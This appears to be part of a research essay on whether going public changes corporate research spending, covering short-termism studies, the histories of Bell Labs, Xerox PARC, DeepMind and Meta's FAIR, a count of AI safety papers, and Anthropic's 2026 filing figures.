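In the interviews, 15 of the 20 executives thought that every company would or should make sacrifices to avoid missing a target, as long as it stayed within accounting rules and the sacrifice wasn't too large. The possible actions included postponing or cancelling research, delaying hiring, trimming the travel budget and persuading customers to order early. Many executives saw such sacrifices as the lesser evil because they expected investors to overreact to a missed target.

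These findings, however, are questionnaire answers rather than observed decisions. Only 10.4 per cent of the people approached responded, and they may not be typical. The 80 per cent figure combines research with advertising and maintenance, so an executive could agree without intending to cut research spending. Graham and colleagues also describe the sacrifices that managers would make to meet expectations as small or moderate.

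Companies also face pressure from outside the stock market. One finance chief at a private company that relied on bank loans said that it had to smooth its earnings so that the bank wouldn't get nervous. A private AI laboratory that has large debts or expects to need another funding round could feel much the same pressure as a listed one.

Edmans and colleagues looked for this behaviour in company accounts. Chief executives tend to sell shares when they vest, so one with many shares vesting this quarter has a reason to want a high share price now. Stein's model represents this incentive by π, the fraction of shares a manager is about to sell. Measuring actual sales would be misleading, because a chief executive with bad news about the company may both sell shares and cut investment. Vesting dates avoid most of this problem, since boards usually set them years in advance.

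The sample covers 26,724 quarters served by chief executives of listed US companies from 2006 to 2010. Nothing vested in 62 per cent of those quarters, and the average amount vesting was $785,000. When the amount was one standard deviation higher, annualised growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2 per cent of the company's total assets. This equals 11 per cent of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year for a company of median size. The effect is small because chief executives held about seven times as much in unvested shares, so badly damaging the company would have cost them more than they gained.

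Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in quarters when more shares vested, and chief executives concentrated their share sales just after such guidance. Edmans and colleagues cite separate work, co-written by Edmans, showing that chief executives move news into the months when their shares vest. An AI company could time a research announcement in the same way without changing the research.

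The spending cuts have at least two innocent explanations. Executives might normally spend too much, in which case pressure from the share price would do some good, as Jensen argued. Or boards might schedule shares to vest when they expect few good investments. Edmans and colleagues tested both ideas indirectly. If executives were cutting waste, other measures of performance should have improved, but neither operating costs relative to sales nor sales growth changed. If boards were timing the vesting, the link between vesting and spending cuts should have been weaker for shares granted at least two years earlier, when prospects were harder to foresee, but it remained.

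This evidence for a causal effect on spending is fairly convincing. It is much weaker on whether the cuts did lasting harm, because accounts record how much a company invests, not how good the cancelled projects were. Edmans (2019) acknowledged in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that even if incentives cause an action, it is difficult to show that the action erodes long-term value.

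### Companies that need outside money

A listing also brings in cash, which matters most to companies whose plans cost more than they earn. *Financial dependence and innovation* (Acharya and Xu, 2017) separated industries by this need, measured as the share of capital spending that companies couldn't cover from their own cash flow. Biotechnology is typical of industries that depend on outside finance, and tobacco is typical of those that don't.

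In a draft of the paper, Acharya and Xu matched 1,717 private US companies with public ones of similar size in the same industry, using financial data for 1994 to 2004. They measured research spending, the number of patents and how often later patents cited them. They also scored each patent's originality as

originality = 1 − (F₁² + F₂² + …)

where each F is the share of the patent's citations that go to one field of technology. A patent that cites only one field scores 0, and one that draws equally on four fields scores 0.75.

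They then tried to separate the effect of listing from existing differences between companies that list and those that do not. In one test, they compared 385 companies before and after listing with 385 similar companies that stayed private. In another, they took companies that had withdrawn their first attempt to list and compared those that later listed with those that never did.

| Comparison in Acharya and Xu's draft | Industries that depend on outside finance | Industries that mostly finance themselves |
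|---|---|---|
| Matched public and private companies | About four more patents a year at public companies, and of higher quality | No significant difference |
| Before and after a listing | Research spending, patents, citations and originality rose | Mostly no significant difference |
| Listing after an earlier withdrawal | Research spending, patents and originality rose | No improvement |

A third test used NASDAQ's minimum asset requirement for new listings, which was $4 million and later $6 million. Companies just above the minimum could list more easily than otherwise similar companies just below it. Those that listed tended to have more and better patents. The comparison is clever, but it concerns very small companies.

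Acharya and Xu also checked for short-termism. Public companies that needed outside money manipulated their earnings through operating decisions less than other public companies did, and the more innovative ones did so even less. One possible reason is that companies that must keep going back to investors want to protect their reputations.

Acharya and Xu seem to disagree with Bernstein about patent quality, although the two papers partly measure different things, since a company can spend more on research and file more patents while its average patent gets worse. The idea that listing is good for companies that need money and bad for the rest doesn't explain the disagreement. Most US companies that list come from industries that depend on outside finance, as Acharya and Xu point out, so Bernstein's sample must have contained many of them. Purchases of other companies' technology don't explain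 it either, because Acharya and Xu's results held among companies that had made no acquisitions.

Bernstein's result on quality deserves more weight because a market fall is close to pure luck, whereas a company that lists at the second attempt may have achieved something in the meantime. Acharya and Xu have more direct evidence about research budgets, which rose in their study.

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, found that private US companies invested substantially more overall than public ones of the same size, in the same industry and with similar opportunities. Private companies also adjusted their investment about four times as strongly when opportunities changed. The data on private companies cover more than 400,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011.

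To test whether short-termism was responsible, Asker and colleagues measured how strongly each company's share price responded to earnings news. Where prices didn't respond, public companies adjusted their investment as readily as private ones. The more prices responded, the less readily public companies adjusted, while private companies behaved the same throughout. Stein's model predicts this pattern, because managers gain little from inflating earnings that investors ignore. A general preference among public-company managers for avoiding effort and difficult decisions would explain it much less well.

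The comparison assumes that private companies face less short-term pressure because they have few owners, who often manage the company themselves. That is reasonable for a family manufacturer but less so for OpenAI, which has many outside investors. A more basic limit is that the database of private companies has no figures for research spending, which is one reason Acharya and Xu used a different one. The fourfold difference is therefore about investment in things like equipment and buildings, and citing it as evidence about research goes beyond what was measured.

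### How far the results apply to AI laboratories

Patents are a poor measure of what AI laboratories produce. Much of the value is in trained models, papers and secret techniques, and theorems are not patentable. A decline like the one Bernstein found could happen at an AI laboratory and barely show up in patent records. Citations to papers are an alternative, but only while the company keeps publishing. If it starts to keep its best work secret, its research will seem to get worse even if it is improving.

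The laboratories are also far larger than the companies in these studies. The median company in Edmans, Fang and Lewellen's sample had total assets of $856 million. Anthropic held about 150 times that in cash and short-term investments before it listed. A laboratory that spends more on computing than it earns depends heavily on outside finance by Acharya and Xu's measure, as did the companies for which they found a favourable result. But listing helped those companies because it relieved a shortage of money, and Anthropic had already raised huge sums privately. OpenAI may have more to gain, since its November funding round fell well short of its target. More money for research also needn't mean more for science programmes, which Acharya and Xu's spending figures don't list separately.

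Bernstein's estimate comes from companies that a few bad weeks on the stock market could deter from going public. Anthropic was probably not one of them, since investors ordered about six times the shares available. Comparing Anthropic's research with OpenAI's in a few years' time would not isolate the effect of going public either. OpenAI's chief executive gave safety work as the reason for waiting, so market luck didn't decide which of the two listed. Any later difference in their research could come from their strategies, staff or customers, and a comparison of only two companies can't average these out.

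The voting control that Anthropic's founders keep should weaken the pressure but may not remove it. In Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's survey, companies dominated by insiders were more willing to make moderate sacrifices for smooth earnings. Insiders own a lot of shares and care what they are worth. Edmans and colleagues found that the link between vesting and spending cuts was generally weaker at larger and younger companies, and at those with more large shareholders. Anthropic fits all three descriptions, but it is so much larger than the companies they studied that their result is only a rough guide.

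For many inventors in Bernstein's sample, a listing was probably the first good chance to sell shares. Employees of AI companies may have sold some of theirs years earlier in tender offers, so any departures due to new wealth could be spread over a longer period, and some could come before the listing. A researcher who counted only departures after the listing would then underestimate the effect of wealth or attribute an existing trend to the listing.

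The vesting study suggests watching the dates when Anthropic's staged lock-up allows employees and officers to sell. They know these dates in advance, and the founders have to wait longest. If the people who set research budgets respond to their own chances to sell, the pressure from the founders should come later than the pressure from other officers. This would be hard to detect, however. Edmans and colleagues needed thousands of company-quarters to find an effect equal to 11 per cent of average investment, and Anthropic's spending is growing so fast that a change of that size would not be visible in its accounts.

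The shift from inventing to buying may apply to some kinds of AI research more than others. A listed laboratory can use its shares to buy a start-up with a better coding tool or a cheaper way to run models. It can't so easily buy research on number theory or on whether future systems might escape human control, because few start-ups can make a living from either. If listed laboratories let some of their own research decline and buy substitutes, the areas without sellers would shrink.

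How soon any of this happens depends partly on how strongly Anthropic's share price reacts to its first few quarterly reports. In Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist's data, the difference between public and private companies disappeared where share prices did not react to earnings news.

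## The record of company laboratories, in case histories and counts of papers

Most of the companies in those studies did little basic research. A few large companies have done a lot, and their histories show in more detail where the money came from and why it stopped. Counts of scientific papers help show whether these famous cases are typical.

### Bell Labs

AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, set up Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925. Researchers there invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published the founding paper of information theory a year later. Others wrote the Unix operating system and discovered the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

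TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable* (2021) named Bell Labs as the closest comparison for DeepMind and OpenAI. The main protection for Bell Labs' research was price regulation. Regulators let its parent company, AT&T, charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return on its investment. AT&T's local telephone companies paid it a percentage of their revenue, and part of this went to research, so telephone customers covered the cost in their bills whether or not anything useful came of it. The article credited Bell Labs' success to freedom from quarterly earnings and shareholders' incentives, but AT&T was a listed company with more shareholders than any other in the country.

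Cutting research would have done little for AT&T's shareholders, because regulators could have made the company pass the savings on to customers as lower prices. The pressure on earnings that Stein described was therefore weak at AT&T.

The monopoly also helped because AT&T made, installed and ran nearly the whole network, so it could use an improvement to almost any part of it, and no competitor could use the same improvement to take its customers. The research also helped AT&T argue that the country was better off with a monopoly. In return, AT&T gave up much of the value of its discoveries. To settle an antitrust case in 1956, it agreed to stay out of most unregulated businesses and to license its existing patents, mostly free of charge, and other companies made most of the money from the transistor.

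A second antitrust case led to the 1984 break-up, in which AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. These had paid part of Bell Labs' bills. AT&T kept most of the laboratory and began to pay for its research out of profits. It also kept its manufacturing business and its long-distance service, where it now had to compete on price.

But the decline was slow. In 1985 Steven Chu and colleagues at Bell Labs first used lasers to cool atoms in all three dimensions, work that later earned Chu a share of a Nobel Prize. In 1996 AT&T spun off its manufacturing business and most of Bell Labs as Lucent Technologies, whose stock market listing was the largest in US history up to then. Lucent's shares soared in the dot-com boom, then lost nearly all their value when telephone companies stopped buying equipment. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and two years later the combined company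 withdrew from basic research in materials and semiconductor physics.

A stock market listing was therefore part of this history, but it came twelve years after the laboratory lost its guaranteed income and twelve years before its basic physics research ended. Competition and the collapse of Lucent's market would probably have put pressure on the research under private ownership too. No AI laboratory has an arrangement like the old one. Google's advertising profits come closest, but no regulator guarantees them, and Google's shareholders gain from any money it doesn't spend.

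### Xerox PARC

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970, when patents gave the company most of the copier market. Copier profits paid for the research. PARC's location in California, across the country from Xerox's headquarters, also protected it. By the mid-1970s, PARC's researchers had personal computers with a mouse and on-screen windows, connected to laser printers by a network called Ethernet.

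Xerox did well from the laser printer, which resembled a copier and sold to customers Xerox's sales staff already knew. By most accounts, it earned far more than PARC cost. Xerox gained much less from PARC's computers. In 1981 it started selling the Star, an office computer based on PARC's work, for more than $16,000, and few businesses bought it. Xerox had let Apple's engineers see PARC's work in 1979, in connection with a deal that allowed Xerox to buy Apple shares before Apple went public, and Apple used similar ideas in the Macintosh. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, left to found 3Com, and John Warnock and Charles Geschke left to found Adobe.

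Xerox captured the value of inventions that suited its existing business and lost most of the rest, much as Nelson expected of a company with a narrow range of products. This is a better lesson than the usual one, that Xerox failed to notice what it had. PARC also illustrates Arrow's point about employees, because those who left took knowledge that patents didn't cover.

PARC lost its protection gradually. Xerox settled an antitrust case in 1975 by agreeing to license its copier patents, and Japanese manufacturers then took much of its market. Robert Taylor, who had led the computer science laboratory, resigned in 1983 after conflicts with management, and many colleagues followed. Xerox made PARC a separate subsidiary in 2002 and gave it to the research institute SRI International in 2023. Xerox was listed on the stock market when it opened PARC and throughout PARC's best years, so the listing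 doesn't explain why PARC's researchers had freedom or why they lost it.

### DeepMind's accounts

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said he chose Google over a higher offer from Meta because he thought Google's computing power would speed up the research. For years afterwards, DeepMind ran largely independently, with its parent's money and hardware and the freedom to choose long-range problems, according to Smith in the technology publication Sifted.

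DeepMind Technologies Limited is a British company, so it has to publish accounts. Its *Report and Financial Statements* (2018) put its 2017 expenses at £334 million and its turnover at £54 million. Its loss grew by more than half in 2018 as staff costs nearly doubled to £400 million, according to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. By then DeepMind owed £1.04 billion, including £883 million to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

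| £ million | Turnover | Running costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | 334 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | 568 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 174 |

DeepMind's 2019 accounts record that another Alphabet company waived £1.1 billion of its loans and interest that year. *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reported that the parent had also agreed to keep funding the laboratory. The waiver turned a loan that DeepMind had little prospect of repaying into an open subsidy. It cost Alphabet's shareholders nothing further, because DeepMind had already spent the money.

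The losses ended in 2020. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2021) shows that payments from other Alphabet companies roughly tripled that year, to £826 million. DeepMind has no outside customers, so Alphabet in effect decides how much it earns. TechTalks repeated a source's suggestion to CNBC that the jump could be "creative accounting". Since then turnover has exceeded running costs by 6 to 19 per cent a year, which looks more like a fee added to costs than market income.

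Alphabet also controls much of DeepMind's costs. Other companies in the group employ DeepMind's staff, and DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 attributes that year's £277 million fall in expenses to lower charges from the group. DeepMind's record profit in 2024 and its losses before 2020 are therefore not evidence of how valuable its research was.

Running costs are a better guide to how much research Alphabet was willing to support, at least until 2023. They roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2023, and kept rising in 2020 and 2021 as losses turned to profits. After 2023 the figures are harder to use, because the laboratory called Google DeepMind also includes people outside the British company. Each year's accounts give a single total for everything from protein biology to work on Google's products.

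### What happened to DeepMind's independence

DeepMind produced its best-known scientific result, AlphaFold, during the years of heavy losses. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, a problem that biologists had worked on for 50 years. Hassabis told Fortune that being part of Google gave DeepMind the resources and time for such problems. He and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker of the University of Washington. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that DeepMind's prize-winning research was conceived, carried out and paid for by a company laboratory.

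DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. In an April 2026 interview with the journalist Cleo Abram, Hassabis recalled a 2021 meeting about letting scientists submit proteins one at a time. He worked out that, at about ten seconds each, DeepMind could instead predict the structures of all 200 million known proteins within a year. That is about 63 years of work for one machine but very little for Google's data centres, so once AlphaFold existed, publishing everything cost almost nothing. More than 3 million researchers have since used it. Alphabet kept a way to profit from later work through Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company it set up to build on AlphaFold.

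Even in this period, DeepMind's leaders wanted firmer protection than a patient owner could give, and they spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) describes a partial spin-out as one option. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (techyes) describes another, a legal structure like that of a non-profit organisation. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, so the laboratory's freedom continued to depend on what Alphabet wanted from it. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

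That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. Hassabis told Fortune that a practical reason for the merger was that even Google didn't have enough compute for two separate attempts to build the most advanced models. The combined laboratory, which Hassabis calls the "engine room" of Google, supplies models to products such as Search and YouTube. Customers' requests now use the same chips as research. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Hassabis spoke of having to balance serving models against training them.

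A small change in DeepMind's accounts fits this history. The *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, gives the company's mission as solving intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity". The mission in the next year's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of lives, and does not mention science. Few people read such passages, and they are not a reliable guide to a company's budget. DeepMind also paid its parent a dividend of £175 million for 2023, but the money stayed within Alphabet.

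### Limits on publishing

DeepMind also became slower to share its work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists, that the company had made its review process stricter (techxpgaming, *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research*, 2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considers strategic have to wait six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

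DeepMind reportedly held back some papers because of their conclusions, and not only to stop competitors from copying new techniques. Researchers said that the company withheld work showing Google's own models performing poorly, and also work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. This matters for safety research, much of which consists of finding faults in models. According to Joshua Berkowitz's summary of its response, DeepMind said that deciding early what researchers can publish spares them wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

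The Financial Times linked DeepMind's more commercial role to investors' concern that Google had lost its early lead in AI. But Alphabet's shares traded publicly both when DeepMind published freely and when it stopped doing so. The difference was a strong new competitor, and investors reacted to it as Google's managers did. A private company in Google's position might well have done the same.

The restrictions may have led some staff to leave. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the data firm Zeki showing that, of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, a quarter had gone to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggested that the publication rules had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. They may be right, but the departures also coincided with very high pay offers elsewhere and trouble with products.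 Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 and missed both that date and another in July, according to Fortune (2026).

In 2025 Hassabis told The Guardian that, given the choice, DeepMind would have "left it in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold", as quoted in Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*. When Abram brought this up, Hassabis described an ideal in which the best scientists worked together on general AI, as physicists do at CERN, and took perhaps ten or twenty years longer, while specialised systems like AlphaFold produced benefits in the meantime. He blamed "ferocious commercial pressure" for what happened instead, and also named rivalry between the United States and China. But he also saw advantages in this course, since progress is faster, the public can use systems only months behind those in the laboratories, and millions of users find faults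 that internal testing misses.

This is good evidence that the head of a major laboratory felt pushed away from science, but weaker evidence of how much science the laboratory gave up. DeepMind still runs scientific projects, and a larger, more commercial laboratory could spend more on them than the old one did, even if they received a smaller share of its budget. Hassabis has also argued that commercial success allows Google to keep offering AlphaFold for free.

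### Meta's FAIR

Facebook, now Meta, founded its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, known as FAIR, in 2013, the year after it went public. Its first director, Yann LeCun, insisted on open publication. The laboratory released PyTorch, software that most AI researchers now use, and the first of Meta's Llama language models. FAIR shows that a public company can start basic research.

Meta's FAIR laboratory is also an example of how quickly companies can cut research. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many users in 2025, and the company reorganised its AI work around a new group, hired at great expense to build more capable models. That October it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR but none in the new group. The next month, Yann LeCun announced that he would leave to found a start-up and pursue a different kind of AI.

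Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of its shareholder votes, so outside shareholders couldn't have forced these cuts. Such control may let founders protect research from shareholders, but it doesn't protect research that the founders themselves decide is less urgent. Meta's leaders were reacting to competitors' models, as Google's managers were.

### What the histories leave out

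Bell Labs, PARC and DeepMind all had a parent with large profits from a business that competitors couldn't easily attack. In each case, researchers lost some of their freedom when that business came under threat. The pattern is plausible, but people chose to study these laboratories because they were successful. Few historians write about a company laboratory that spent freely for twenty years and discovered nothing important. If there were many such laboratories, monopoly profits might support a good deal of waste, as Jensen suspected, as well as occasional breakthroughs like the transistor. No one knows how many dominant companies never built such a laboratory, either.

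Memory also distorts the reasons for the endings. A break-up or merger has a date, so it is easy to treat as the turning point, whereas a gradual change in which projects get approved leaves few traces. One clear case is enough to show that research can lose its protection without a listing. Case histories can't establish how often a listing is the cause, but counting what many companies did helps with that.

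### The decline in company science

*The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) measures science at large listed US companies between 1980 and 2006 by the number of papers their staff published in scientific journals. Publication fell over the period in a range of industries, which is consistent with Arrow and Nelson's arguments.

Arora and colleagues also estimated how much investors valued the research, by comparing companies' stock-market values with the number of papers and patents they had accumulated, allowing for differences in other assets. If two companies are otherwise alike and the one with more papers is worth more, investors presumably value the science, or something that goes with it. The value associated with papers fell over the period, while the value associated with patents held steady. Arora and colleagues concluded that companies still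 wanted the products of science but not the research capacity that generates them.

The decline in company papers seemed to go with globalisation and with companies concentrating on fewer lines of business, which fits Nelson's argument about companies with few products. AT&T's break-up is an extreme example of this narrowing. A narrower company can still get science from universities or buy start-ups, as Bernstein's newly listed companies bought technology. Arora and colleagues concluded that the main cause was neither companies doing as much science as before but keeping more of it secret, nor science becoming less useful to inventors, in part because inventors went on drawing on scientific papers.

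The companies in the study had already listed, so the decline can't be an effect of going public. It could reflect growing pressure from investors, which is consistent with the falling value of papers. But investors may have noticed that companies were getting less out of their own science. The study can't fully separate these explanations, since managers would cut research whether they were responding to the share price or to poor returns.

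*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), a later paper by Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer, is closer to DeepMind's situation. It covers about 800,000 company publications from 1980 to 2015 and traces which companies' patents cited them. Companies produced more research when their own inventors used it and less when competitors did. This evidence suggests that Google's experience with the transformer would make almost any company more cautious, whoever owned it.

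The 2018 paper's study period ended before the AI laboratories existed, and for a while the laboratories went against the trend. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts 969 papers on generative AI from Google DeepMind between January 2020 and March 2025, more than from any of six leading US universities. The study also examines the topics of the companies' papers.

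### A count of AI safety papers

Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers whose title or abstract contained terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic and lacked papers that companies publish only on their own websites, so the researchers added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites. They left out system cards, documents companies release with a new model to describe its tests and risks.

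The result was 9,439 papers. From their titles and abstracts, an OpenAI model classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, a broad category that runs from alignment to bias. To avoid counting joint papers twice, Strauss and colleagues divided each one by its authors' affiliations, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, adds half a paper to OpenAI's total. By this count, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities', so the companies did not neglect safety in general.

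The companies' safety work was mostly about alignment and about testing models, usually before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues searched all the papers, not only those on safety, for words related to eight topics to see who studied problems with products already in use. They found 67 company papers, or 4 per cent of all company papers, and 217 university papers, or 6 per cent of all university papers. They argue that companies avoid such research because it could hurt sales, attract regulators or help people who sue them.

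If the companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published only about 26 more papers, or roughly one more per company per year. The gap varies by topic. The percentages below are each topic's share of all the generative AI papers from each group.

| Topic of the keywords | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
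| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Companies wrote about false statements and coding errors at twice the universities' rate, and about flattery and persuasion at nearly the same rate as universities. These are faults of the companies' own products, which suggests that companies were not avoiding embarrassing subjects. The universities' overall lead comes entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. Without those three subjects, the companies are slightly ahead, at 2.9 per cent against 2.2.

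Commercial incentives could still explain part of this. Customers want fewer errors, so research on errors pays for itself, as Tsoy's model would suggest. Nobody buys a model because it does less to spread misinformation, and the companies published little about that. Companies also have records of how people use their products, which university researchers mostly can't see, so it is striking that they don't lead in research on products in use.

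Differences in expertise explain the medical papers at least as well. Several of these universities have medical schools and hospitals, and all six have business schools, whose staff study medicine and finance, while an AI company has few doctors. The choice of keywords also affects the counts, because any abstract containing "financial" counts towards finance. Only 18 per cent of the finance papers and 26 per cent of the medical ones were also classed as safety research, so most probably describe uses of AI rather than harms from it.

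Researchers' beliefs are another possible cause. Strauss and colleagues themselves partly blame the view that the main danger lies in the model itself and in catastrophes that have yet to happen. Someone who holds this view will study alignment before medical chatbots. Many people joined AI laboratories because they held it, so it could shape the research even at a company that never needed to make a profit.

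The count also misses unpublished research and work reported only in system cards, which Strauss and colleagues excluded. A company might study thousands of harmful conversations, change its product and tell nobody. Commercial motives could explain the secrecy, but keeping research secret is different from not doing it. Users may be just as safe as if the company had published the work, though outsiders can't check it or learn from it.

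The same problem affects the trend at DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public research on generative AI declined broadly between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and suggested both deliberate secrecy and the laboratory's shift to products as reasons. A six-month embargo would lower the yearly count only until the delayed papers appeared. A permanent fall would mean that DeepMind was either doing less research of the kind it used to publish or keeping more of it secret for good. The data stop in March 2025, too early to show whether the fall was temporary or permanent.

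## What audited accounts and filings show about research spending

DeepMind has no outside customers, so its accounts can't show whether its research pays for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to the public, and readers can compare these companies' research spending with what they earn.

A Form S-1 must include audited annual accounts, so an outside accounting firm has checked Anthropic's results up to the end of 2025. Its figures for 2026 are unaudited. OpenAI's draft S-1 is still confidential, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from the press.

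### Anthropic's results in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's first public filing covered the period to the end of June 2026, and the 2 November amendment added the third quarter. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026) gives the annual and half-year results, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the second- and third-quarter results. Subtracting the second-quarter results from the half-year results gives those for the first quarter.

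| $ billion | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.59 | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.33 | about 3.4 | about 5.6 | about 10 |
| Operating result | −8.06 | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end | 20.3 | not reported separately | 131.7 | about 132 |

The last cash figure, about $132 billion, is an estimate that assumes Anthropic had not drawn on its bank credit line. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) put the company's available funds at $146.6 billion at the end of September, including the credit line, which was worth $15 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

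Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter because of two expenses. It spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute ordered years ahead. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Operating costs rose by about two-thirds in the last full quarter before the listing. Managers with the short-termism that Stein described could have put off some of that spending to impress investors with a second profit in a row. The increase is therefore evidence against a general squeeze on spending before the listing. It is weaker evidence about research spending, because Anthropic may have rented much of the extra compute to serve customers, and investors were watching its sales growth closely.

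In the first half of 2026, customers covered the cost of Anthropic's research, and most of the investors' money stayed in the bank. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), and it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment. One reason cash flow was positive despite the operating loss is that Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which uses no cash.

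Anthropic's spending on equipment was low because other companies buy most of the chips it uses. In some arrangements, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reported that the first such deal raised $35 billion. A large cash reserve presumably makes lenders and suppliers more willing to sign such contracts, so investors' money may support the research even when Anthropic doesn't spend it.

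### The $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was about five times its revenue. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor lends a company $1 billion in return for a note that can become 1 per cent of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the note's value rises from $1 billion to $3 billion. Accounting rules treat the note as a debt, so the company records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid no one. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears. The real cost falls on the other shareholders, who now own a smaller part of the company.

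Anthropic's valuation rose steeply, and it had borrowed billions in this way from backers such as Amazon and Google. The calculation for the half-year runs as follows:

| First half of 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16,286 |
| Operating costs | −16,979 |
| **Operating loss** | **−693** |
| Fair-value charge on convertible notes and similar instruments | −72,388 |
| All other non-operating items and taxes, net | −7,667 |
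| **Net loss** | **−80,748** |

The fair-value charge makes up 90 per cent of the net loss, and the operating loss less than 1 per cent. Subtracting both leaves $7.7 billion. That figure is net of the interest Anthropic earned on its cash, which *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) puts at more than $1 billion, so the other charges must have come to more than $8.7 billion.

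As its valuation climbed, Anthropic recorded fair-value charges of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, although Muppidi and Hirsch call the charge a one-time item. It should shrink as lenders exchange their notes for shares, but it could grow again because Anthropic can borrow up to another $77 billion in convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

The net loss can be a misleading guide to research budgets. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made its first operating profit but also a net loss of $66.3 billion (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). Fast sales growth was the underlying cause of both, since it raised the company's profit and its valuation. A higher valuation makes it easier to raise money for research, but it also increases the net loss.

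The operating result excludes these financing effects but includes the cost of research, so it shows roughly how much of that cost revenue can cover. It can also include costs unrelated to how much research a company can afford, such as the $1.5 billion legal settlement in Anthropic's 2025 operating loss. A company can also improve its operating result by cutting research, so the result has to be read alongside research spending.

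### What counts as research and development

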